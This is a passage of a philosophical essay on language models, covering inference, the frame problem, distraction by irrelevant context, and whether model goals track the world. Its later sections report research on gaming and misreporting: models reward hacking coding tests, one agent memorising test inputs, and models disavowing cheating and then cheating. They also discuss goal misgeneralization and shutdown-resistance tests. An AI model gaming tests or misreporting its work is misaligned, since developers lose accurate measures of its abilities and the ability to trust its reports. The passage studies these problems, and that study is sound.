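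They then consider whether a message might have a rational effect in a less demanding way, by redirecting the model's attention. They draw on the philosopher Susanna Siegel's *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), which, as they report it, holds that attention is open to rational assessment only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. Turning towards a gunshot is neither rational nor irrational. The employer's attention to surnames is irrational if it results from a conclusion the employer inferred from a prejudice. To find out whether a model's attention can be assessed this way, one would first have to know whether the model makes inferences, which was the original question.

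Because of this circularity, attention can't serve as independent evidence of inference, though models might still make inferences and their attention could still be rational. Experiments can also test part of Siegel's condition. In Qwen3-VL, the binding heads match a word to a panel, and that match usually determines which panel the gaze heads read. An earlier result therefore controls where the model attends. It is unclear whether such a result is ever the conclusion of an inference, and matching a word to a panel hardly seems to qualify.

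Suppose a company uses a language model to screen CVs, and interventions show that its attention heads carry information from the surnames to the final score. If training merely linked certain names with low scores, the model's attention isn't irrational on Siegel's account, although the company would be wrong to use the model. If the model first concluded that people with those names are unreliable, and that conclusion directed its attention, the charge of irrationality would at least make sense. The attention weights could be the same in both cases.

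## Whether models pick out what is relevant

A model planning a safe dinner for Rex has to find the one line about kidney disease in his two-hundred-page file without working out what every other line implies for the meal. The frame problem is the general question of how a reasoner finds the few facts that bear on a task without checking all the others. The name comes from a narrower problem in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces how philosophers broadened it.

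### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot reasons by logic from a list of stored facts, and its designer gives it two rules. After the robot paints an object, the object has the new colour. After the robot moves an object, the object is in the new place. The robot paints a red cup blue and carries it from the cupboard to the table. It can deduce that the cup is on the table but not that the cup is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a cup changes its colour.

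The designer could add "frame axioms", which are rules about what an action leaves unchanged. But with *M* actions and *N* properties, the robot needs almost *M* × *N* of these rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000. It would be better to have one default rule, that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion, and the robot must be able to withdraw the conclusion that a cup's color is unchanged if it learns that the cup was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers have since developed logics that allow such exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical problem is more or less solved.

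The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a broader problem in how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly true as it acts. When the robot takes the cup from the cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon in the cup moves with it. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't check every belief each time it moved an arm, but if it updated only the beliefs its goal involved, it would miss the spoon. Jerry Fodor called this problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

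Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on context. The important result of moving the cup is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or the bare patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising the context also means picking out relevant features, which requires a broader context, and so on without end.

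Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards such objections as only superficially related to the original problem, and language models are a good reason to separate the two. A language model has no list of sentences to update, so the logical problem doesn't arise in its original form. It also doesn't have to skip most of its input to save time, since attention can compare the current position with every earlier one. But a search engine can also find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, and this doesn't explain how anyone would work out that those were the things to look for. Similarly, an attention head will give the line about Rex's kidneys a high weight only if the model has already computed a query that matches it.

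### Whether relevance requires a life to lose

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can fully solve the broader problem. "Relevance realization" is their term for the process by which an organism picks out what matters to it, and they believe that even bacteria do it. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the relevant ones have no single property in common.
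2. An algorithm works only in a "small world", with a defined goal, a set of possible actions and a range of solutions to search.
3. Turning a large world into a small one requires selecting the relevant features. An algorithm that did the selecting would need its own small world, which starts a regress.
4. So no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization.
5. Features are relevant only in relation to goals, and only a system that has to keep itself alive has goals of its own.
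6. So algorithms never even face the problem of relevance.

Step 1 is plausible, and Fodor also held that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Step 2 is more doubtful, because a program doesn't need a list of the situations it will handle. Language models routinely respond to sentences nobody has written before. Jaeger and colleagues answer that programmers still supply the frame, if only implicitly. Developers do fix a model's tokens, its design and its measure of error. But a fixed alphabet hardly limits what people can write about, so a fixed set of tokens may not limit what a model can respond to.

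The regress in step 3 is a problem for any reasoner that has to work out which features to consider before it considers them. Organisms escape it because they start with habits. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins through an inherited habit, shaped by trial and error over many generations. Jaeger and colleagues count this as relevance realization even though it is inflexible. A trained network also starts with habits shaped by earlier trial and error. If an inherited habit can stop the regress for a bacterium, it's hard to see why a trained one couldn't stop it for a network. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the bacterium has goals of its own, but the argument would then depend on step 5.

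Step 4 depends heavily on the word "completely". Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and they allow that algorithms can "mimic" relevance realization. Gödel's theorems don't stop computers from proving many others. Similarly, a model might fail to capture relevance realization completely and still find the relevant facts as reliably as people, who also overlook things. We therefore can't predict from step 4 how well a model will do on a test.

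The case for step 5 starts with living cells, which continually make the parts that keep them going. A cell that fails to do this dies, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. On this view, a machine has only the purposes that people give it, and nothing motivates it because it isn't fragile in the way a living thing is. Cojocariu's objection to language models similarly relies on the idea that something must be at stake for the system. But people often pick out relevant facts when their survival isn't involved, as when someone reads a railway timetable for a stranger. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that goals come from the struggle to survive, even though most goals aren't about survival. They would still need to show that a goal with a different origin couldn't make anything relevant.

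Another, simpler reply is that relevance to a task doesn't require a stake in survival. A fact is relevant to a task if changing the fact would change how the task should be done. Rex's kidney disease is relevant to planning his dinner whether the planner is his owner, a bored temporary worker or a computer program. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe relevance as depending on goals and on whether a situation promotes or impedes them. That description applies equally when someone else sets the goal, as psychologists do when they direct people's attention by giving them a task.

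Jaeger and colleagues would object that whoever sets the task has already turned it into a well-defined problem. This is largely true of school arithmetic. It is even partly true of Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, who tested 13 language models on a task designed to reflect the philosophical problem, because the models still received a written prompt. It is much less true of an instruction such as "keep the dogs healthy", which mentions neither kidneys nor food. However, the reply doesn't show that Rex's health matters to the planner. That leaves three claims someone might make about a model:

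- It *uses* relevant information, meaning that its answers depend on facts that bear on the task and not on other facts.
- It *represents* a fact as relevant, meaning that some internal state stands for the fact's bearing on the task and could be wrong about it.
- Something *matters* to it, meaning that an outcome can be good or bad for the model itself.

Accuracy tests measure only use, while causal interventions can also provide evidence about representation. Neither can establish that anything matters to a model, which is the subject of step 5.

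### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's, which doesn't affect the answer. OpenAI's Codex solved 95 per cent of the original problems when its prompt included a worked example. With an irrelevant sentence, its accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent, and it solved every version that the researchers tried for only 6 per cent of the problems.

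Codex's accuracy was 63.1 per cent when the distracting sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7 per cent when it was unrelated. Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1 per cent. Codex could evidently often solve the problem despite the distracting sentence, but it didn't do so consistently.

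In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on maths problems containing clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. Such a problem might say that a kennel has 40 tins of food, five of them slightly dented, and uses three a day, and ask how many are left after a week. The answer is 19, but a model might subtract the dented tins and answer 14. These clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent across models that included OpenAI's o1-preview, and showing the models several solved examples did not fix the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning formally.

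They also suggest that the training problems contained only necessary information. If so, using every number was a good rule during training, and the failure could be due more to the models' training than to limits on what they can learn. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) rebuilds the test with matched controls to separate the effect of an irrelevant clause from the effect of a longer problem. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, solved 95.0 per cent of the ordinary problems when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy was 94.1 per cent with a neutral clause without digits, 89.8 per cent with a neutral clause containing the same numbers as the distracting one, and 78.0 per cent with the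 distracting clause itself. Accuracy fell only to 91.2 per cent when the added clause required a further step in the solution, so the model had more trouble ignoring the distracting clause than doing an extra step.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lose less accuracy than standard models when a problem contains irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that adding distractors to problems in Bengali lowered the accuracy of standard models by up to 40.7 points and that of reasoning models by 14.2 to 19.9 points. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the amount of irrelevant material and found that it affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic. Training models on problems with strong distractors made them more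 accurate, even on problems unlike those in the training data.

### Distracting documents and conversations

The Bengali and controlled-distractor tests still use short problems, but people also give models long documents and let them use search tools. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distracting material to 11 existing tests: a random document, a random conversation, or text that a language model had written to resemble something useful for the question. They removed material that would have helped. These are some of the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025:

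| Added material | Average of 11 tests | Questions that need several documents | Competition mathematics | Customer service for a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 74.8 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 70.4 |
| Random conversation | 62.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 40.0 |
| Text resembling useful material | 48.0 | 33.0 | 83.2 | 25.2 |

The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores, so it hides how much the drop varied between tasks. The text written to resemble useful material barely affected scores on competition mathematics but more than halved the score on questions that need several documents. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 on those questions. A plausible but false document also tests whether a model relies on the wrong source. A model could correctly identify the document as being about the question and still fail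 because it uses the false information.

Giving the models tools such as a search function and a calculator improved their scores without distractors but lowered them with distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. Accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning got longer when distractors were present, which limits the advantage of reasoning models. The study tested none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show how easily they get distracted.

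Further training again reduced the problem. A small Qwen model averaged 24.6 when the distractors resembled useful material. Rewarding it for correct answers raised its average to 31.5, and also rewarding it for identifying the helpful information raised the average to 33.4. These models improved without acquiring a body, which suggests that the lack of grounding Harnad suspected isn't the only cause of such failures.

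The tests also assume that someone already knows what is relevant, which can be hard to judge. Many search systems rank passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's, but a line about kidney disease may be relevant to "What should Rex eat tonight?" without resembling it. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu (2026) asked language models to judge relevance directly, and they did no better than similarity on a standard test. However, when reasoning models called a passage relevant and the human labels disagreed, Benescu found that the labels were usually wrong. If that's right, the test underestimates the models, but accepting it means trusting one set of human judgements over another.

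A sentence can also be useful without containing any part of the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a small Llama model that completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, "Spanish" became one of its top answers. The sentence about Russia makes clear what kind of answer is wanted, so whether it is irrelevant depends on how clear the task already is.

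### Inside a distracted model

A model may answer wrongly because it misjudged the clause's relevance or for some other reason. To find out which, Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved with a neutral clause but not with a distracting one. They copied the activations at the question's tokens from the neutral version into the distracting version. Copying them at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, copying had only a tenth of that effect, so the model had already extracted whatever caused the error.

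Qu and Gomes think the model uses these layers to plan which operations to perform. When they copied activations between problems that required different operations, the effect faded over the same layers. When the problems differed only in their numbers, the effect dropped sharply at layer 40.

They then looked for attention heads in the planning layers whose attention to the distracting clause affected whether the model began a sentence that used that clause. They found 163 heads that made this more likely and 134 that made it less likely. Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51 per cent of the failed problems, compared with 19 per cent for random heads from other layers.

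The opposing heads evidently do more than mark the clause as irrelevant, because removing them also lowered accuracy on ordinary problems from 100 to 47 per cent. Doubling the 163 heads that favoured using the clause also helped, correcting 33 per cent of the failures, which is hard to explain if those heads only mark the clause as relevant. When Qu and Gomes removed both groups, 91 per cent of the resulting mistakes they examined were wrong or missing operations. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. The altered model gave 398 minutes as the time to cover the whole city.

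Another experiment by Qu and Gomes comes closer to finding a representation of relevance. It compared problems containing a clause that required a further step with problems containing a clause of the same length that didn't. They gave the model a worked solution that left out the further step, then replaced the activations at the solution's last token with those from the problem that didn't need the step. This had little effect at layer 30, but by layer 36 it made the model almost as likely to stop and answer as it was on the problem that didn't need the step.

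The copied state therefore carries information about whether the clause leaves more to do, and the model uses that information. If training gave the state this function, it would misrepresent the task whenever it made the model stop too soon. But the state might represent only that a solution is finished, not that a particular clause is relevant. Researchers could test this by changing the state while the model reads a file such as Rex's and checking whether the model then ignores one line but keeps working. Even if it did, this would not show whether anything matters to the model, because a state can control when a system stops working without the outcome being good or bad for that system.

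## Whether a model's goals are about the world

A language model could refer correctly to the dog Rex, find the line about his kidneys, and still stop as soon as someone ticks the box for his dinner. Whether its goal concerns the dog or the box depends largely on what developers rewarded. Pretraining rewards predicting words people have already written, which the model cannot change. When developers train a model on the results of its actions, its surroundings help determine which of its internal states training preserves.

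### What training rewards

Suppose a company trains a system to make sure the kennel's dogs get their dinner. It could use any of several training signals, and each can stay high on a day when Rex goes hungry:

| Training | What raises the score | How Rex can miss his dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | A high probability for what the staff wrote | The staff wrote "Rex has eaten" out of habit |
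| Human ratings | A rater, or a model that imitates raters, prefers the answer | The answer sounds reassuring |
| Imitation | The same action that a person took in a recorded case | The system tips the tin as the person did, but the tin is empty |
| Automatic tests | A program's check passes | The program checks only the box |
| Measured outcomes | A sensor detects food leaving the bowl | Another dog eats the food |

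The sensor comes closest to Rex, but it detects only something that usually happens when he eats. The order isn't a ranking, since a rater who visits the kennel might notice the empty tin that an automatic test would miss.

### A language model in a text world

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment, reported in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, to control an agent in a simulated room. A program described the agent's view in words and gave it a goal, such as going to a particular object. The model chose from six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up", and received a reward only if it reached the goal. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model's weights to make rewarded choices more likely.

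The researchers calculated the probability the model gave to each command as a piece of text and used these probabilities to choose between commands. They didn't add new outputs for the commands, so training changed the same weights that the model had used for ordinary language.

The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time after 250,000 steps and 90 per cent after about 600,000. A network of the same design that kept only the pretrained word vectors was still below 20 per cent after 1.5 million steps. Pretraining on text had evidently taught the model something it could use in the room.

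Carta and colleagues wanted the model to have "functional grounding", meaning that its processing of symbols can predict and control what happens in some environment. To find out which words it had grounded, they changed the vocabulary after training. Nouns that hadn't occurred in training didn't affect success, but invented names such as "faze dax" lowered it by 13 per cent. They conclude that the model had grounded the words for spatial layout, such as "in front", whatever the objects were called.

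Other changes reduced performance far more. When synonyms replaced the commands, for instance "move ahead" for "go forward", the model succeeded only 12 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent before the training. In French it succeeded 2 per cent of the time on a simple navigation task, compared with 30 per cent for random choices. Someone who knew what "go forward" refers to, and knew that "move ahead" means the same, would have had little trouble. The training seems to have linked results in the room more to particular strings than to the model's existing concepts.

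The experiment also compared reinforcement with imitation on the navigation task. A model that learned from its own attempts succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent with invented names. A model that copied the moves of a program that always succeeds scored 73 per cent, and 63 per cent with invented names. The margins of error for the copying model were about 7 points, so this is modest evidence that a model learns more from its own attempts than from copying.

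The reward depended on where the agent was in the room rather than on human ratings of what it wrote, which makes the selection condition easier to satisfy. But the room was data in a computer program, and the model received it as text, so a state that training selected for tracking a door would track a simulated door.

### Robots and software agents

Some robots now learn from real rooms. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These "vision-language-action" models take in images and instructions and produce movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of the models' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world.

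How true this is depends on the training signal. If a model only learns to reproduce recorded movements, its score depends on matching the person who guided the arm, whether or not the cup reached the table. Success influences training indirectly if engineers discard the failed recordings, and directly if they train the robot on the results of its own attempts. Either way, such robots act on the things their instructions name, so they come closer to Harnad's requirement than a chatbot does. Harnad would still ask whether their abilities are on a human scale.

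Software agents also act, but on files and programs instead of cups. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how developers train them to repair code. The developers start with an old version of a public project, a description of a fault, and hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The agent edits the code and receives a reward if the tests pass. The reward needs no human judge and depends on how the program behaves. But Gui notes that passing the tests only approximates the correct repair that developers want.

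### What a capable agent must contain

An agent that learns from results might conceivably do without any model of its surroundings and just acquire good reactions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible for an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
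- The agent observes the complete state and always has at least two possible actions.
- Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* for every such probability, with an error of at most

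|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose that pushing the kennel door opens it 80 per cent of the time, and that δ is 0.1. The estimate is off by at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and by at most 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. For example, a researcher might make it commit in advance either to the door opening at most *r* times in 100 pushes or to it opening more often. A perfect agent would choose "more often" while *r* is low and switch when *r* reaches about 80. The researcher could learn the door's probability of opening from the value of *r* at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

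The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals never extend beyond their next action. Such an agent has to pick the best action but doesn't need to represent how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices. They also tested their method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states, and it recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

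No robot or chatbot observes all of its surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The extended theorem also requires less of agents, which need to handle only goals that offer two alternatives.

Neither result settles whether the agent's states refer to anything. The original theorem assumes a connection with the environment, because the agent in it receives the true state and has goals about those states. Richens and colleagues also say that they can't tell how an agent uses the information or what it knows. Tree rings also contain information, but an agent that succeeds at long tasks is a better candidate for reference, because training for success tends to preserve the information that success depends on.

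The theorem also places no limit on what an agent's goal can be. The same knowledge of doors, tins and boxes would help a system whether its goal was to feed Rex or to get the box ticked.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even a perfectly accurate reward can produce the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

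During training, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

An agent's success rate may not show whether it is pursuing the intended goal. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent also kept moving right after missing a coin.

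The phrase "as if it were pursuing" needs a definition, because a broken machine can also go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be for a system that pursues some goal and for one that follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, an agent that kept returning to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square had a probability of 0.07.

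The researchers also tried to identify the CoinRun agent's goal. The agent's network had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through in all 114 trials, which showed that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

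In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two. Philosophers have the same difficulty deciding whether a frog's fly detector represents flies or any small, dark, moving thing.

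CoinRun is also awkward for theories that base a state's content on what it was selected for. Training preserved the agent's tendency to go right because going right led to coins. One could therefore say that the tendency's function is to reach coins, and that it malfunctions when the coin moves. But "go right" is a much better predictor of what the agent will do next. A state's history can give it one function while the agent behaves as if it had a different goal, and anyone relying on the agent will care more about its behaviour.

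More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and its agent then went for coins wherever they were. The change to training is small, but designers have to know what the agent might pursue instead of the coin.

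### Passing the test instead of doing the task

The CoinRun agent lost points by pursuing the wrong goal. Language models more often have the opposite problem, called reward hacking, in which they score well without doing what the developers wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a harmless example. OpenAI had trained a model to score other models' answers, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models it scored learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, and the new models picked up the habit.

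People can also reward the wrong thing, particularly when they can't check what a system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. They propose interpreting each rating based on what the rater believed the system had done. A high rating from someone who thinks Rex has eaten would count as evidence that the rater wants Rex to eat, even if Rex hasn't eaten.

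The most detailed figures come from programming. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a full description and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. A database might sort and group records correctly but fail on a request that requires both. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The measure of reward hacking was

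gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

That compiler is a clear case of cheating, but the gap as a whole is not clear evidence of it, because an agent trying to build a working database could also leave faults that only the hidden tests would reveal. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. On these tasks, stronger models generally cheated more. The two findings are compatible, because a more capable programmer makes fewer mistakes and is also better at finding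 ways round a test.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models and tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking. Asking for valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was only 0.6 per cent for a comparison model without DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

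Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR said its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

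These failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the task. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models showed that they could tell what users wanted, and they rejected cheating when asked about it, but cheated anyway. Agents in the *BAITBENCH* experiments often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. A model can therefore have an accurate description of the task available and still do something else.

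### Values and the concepts behind them

It is fairly easy to say what a correct repair to a program would be, but harder to say what human values are. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that it isn't even clear what an AI system would have to learn in order to learn them.

People want other people to be happy, and not just to look happy. But nobody observes happiness directly. People infer it, as they infer the existence of trees and cars from the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth calls such inferred things latent variables in a person's model of the world. If *X* stands for these variables and *u* for how good a situation is by the person's own standards, then the person can only act on an estimate,

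E[*u*(*X*) | what the person has observed],

but what the person cares about is *u*(*X*) itself.

An AI system that learned to maximise the estimate could do so by controlling what people observe. In Wentworth's example, a system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks which is best. A genocide is taking place in one of the worlds, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only when mass graves appear, usually in the news. The system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

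To aim at *u*(*X*) instead, the system needs to connect each variable in the person's model with something in the world or in its own model. Sometimes there is nothing to connect it with. Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, and if ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what would satisfy that value. Wentworth sees a dilemma, because a system that adopts the person's model of the world also adopts the person's mistakes, but a better model may have no place for some of the things the person values.

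Watching what people do can't fully reveal what they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that many different values are consistent with any given behaviour. In Wentworth's most extreme case, someone cares about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect. Even if that person is perfectly rational, their choices contain no information about that value.

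The dilemma is less severe if externalism is right. People who thought that water was an element were wrong about it, but they still referred to H₂O and could want clean water for their children. A system that knew more chemistry could give them what they wanted. Wentworth's claim that talk of values "actually being satisfied" mixes up a person's model with the world seems too strong for water. Externalism doesn't help with ghosts, though. It also explains only what a concept refers to, so developers still need a training signal that leads a system to pursue the same thing.

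### What a model says and what a system does

The easiest way to investigate a model's goals is to ask about them, but in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023), Wentworth warns against treating the model's answer as if it were its behaviour. His example is a conversation in which a user tells a chatbot that it needs to be shut down so that its goals can change, and the chatbot agrees. Some people took the chatbot's agreement as evidence that the model was corrigible, meaning it wouldn't resist correction.

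Wentworth objects that nobody in the conversation was trying to shut anything down. A user who wanted to do that would press a reset button or stop the program. Whether a system is corrigible depends on what it does when it detects such an attempt, and its reply to a question about shutdown may be a poor predictor of that behavior.

Wentworth suggests a better test, using a system that turns a language model's text into plans and carries them out. Researchers could give the system a task, pause it, and insert into its stored observations a report that the user was about to shut it down. They could then see whether its next plan allowed the shutdown and whether it followed that plan. He thinks a good result would be real evidence, but only about that system, and wouldn't rule out problems that don't show in behaviour.

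A reader who later reviewed the post replied that words usually do provide some evidence. For example, someone who introduces himself as John is usually called John. Researchers can measure how much evidence a model's words provide, and the results so far are mixed. The reader asked two Claude models to predict the result of an experiment on one of them, without telling them which model it involved. Only the model from the experiment predicted correctly. METR found that models disavow cheating and then cheat, which is stronger evidence that a model's statements about its goals can be unreliable.

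The discussion also turned to whether trained models pursue reward. The reader cited the researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward only strengthens whatever processing led to it, so a model needn't end up seeking reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past its only source of reward. Another reader answered that language models do pursue reward and that reward hacking is the result. Cheating on tests isn't evidence for either view over the other, because we would expect it both from a model that seeks reward and from one that has acquired a habit of making tests pass. Gui favours an explanation of the second kind, calling the behaviour a shortcut that models learned in faulty training environments.

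### Whether learning the concepts is enough

The optimistic reply to Wentworth is that language models have already learned the relevant human concepts, which is the hard part. People have written a vast amount about health, honesty and happiness, and a model that predicts their writing has to learn how they use those concepts. Wentworth concedes that "tree" picks out a real pattern, which even an alien or an AI system with a very different model of the world could discover. The partial agreement between text and vision models on broad categories supports this. If a model already has the concepts, post-training only has to direct its behaviour towards them.

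Models may have some concepts in a distorted form. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, looked for moral, grammatical and economic "good" in language models' answers and activations. Some of the models mixed up these three kinds of good, which people keep apart. Such a model might give a grammatical sentence a lower score for grammar because it describes something cruel. This doesn't show that models lack a concept of moral goodness, but developers who train a model to be good may be strengthening something broader than they intended.

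A more basic objection is that having a concept doesn't give a system the corresponding goal. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that an AI system may understand what its programmers meant and still care about it "only instrumentally", as a means to its own goal. The evidence on cheating fits this objection better than it fits the idea that models don't know what people want. But it doesn't show that models' behaviour is hard to redirect, since Thaman found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 87.7 per cent. Models that hardly ever cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, which suggests that their training had worked only when they could find an honest solution.

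Causal interventions could help distinguish a missing concept from a misdirected goal. Researchers might find a state in the kennel's system that tracks whether Rex has eaten, and change it to "not eaten" after someone has ticked the box. If the system tries again to feed him, its behaviour depends on whether he has eaten. If it reports that Rex is hungry but doesn't try to feed him, it has the concept, but its behaviour depends on whether the box is ticked. If neither its report nor its behaviour changes, the researchers have probably found a state that the system doesn't use. They would need to repeat the test in situations unlike those in training, because a system that responds to the right thing in familiar cases can respond to a substitute elsewhere.

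It would also help to know how much varied training a language model needs. In CoinRun, varying 2 per cent of the levels was nearly enough to make the agent reliable. If a few cases in which the box and the dog's dinner don't match were enough to make a language model reliable in quite different tasks, the optimistic reply would be much stronger. If each new task needed its own examples, the model's concepts would contribute little to its reliability.

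Both kinds of experiment require researchers to know the truth independently of the signs the model receives. They can do this for a coin, a program or a dog's dinner. For happiness, they would have to rely on what people say and how they behave, which are the same signs a system might have learned to pursue.
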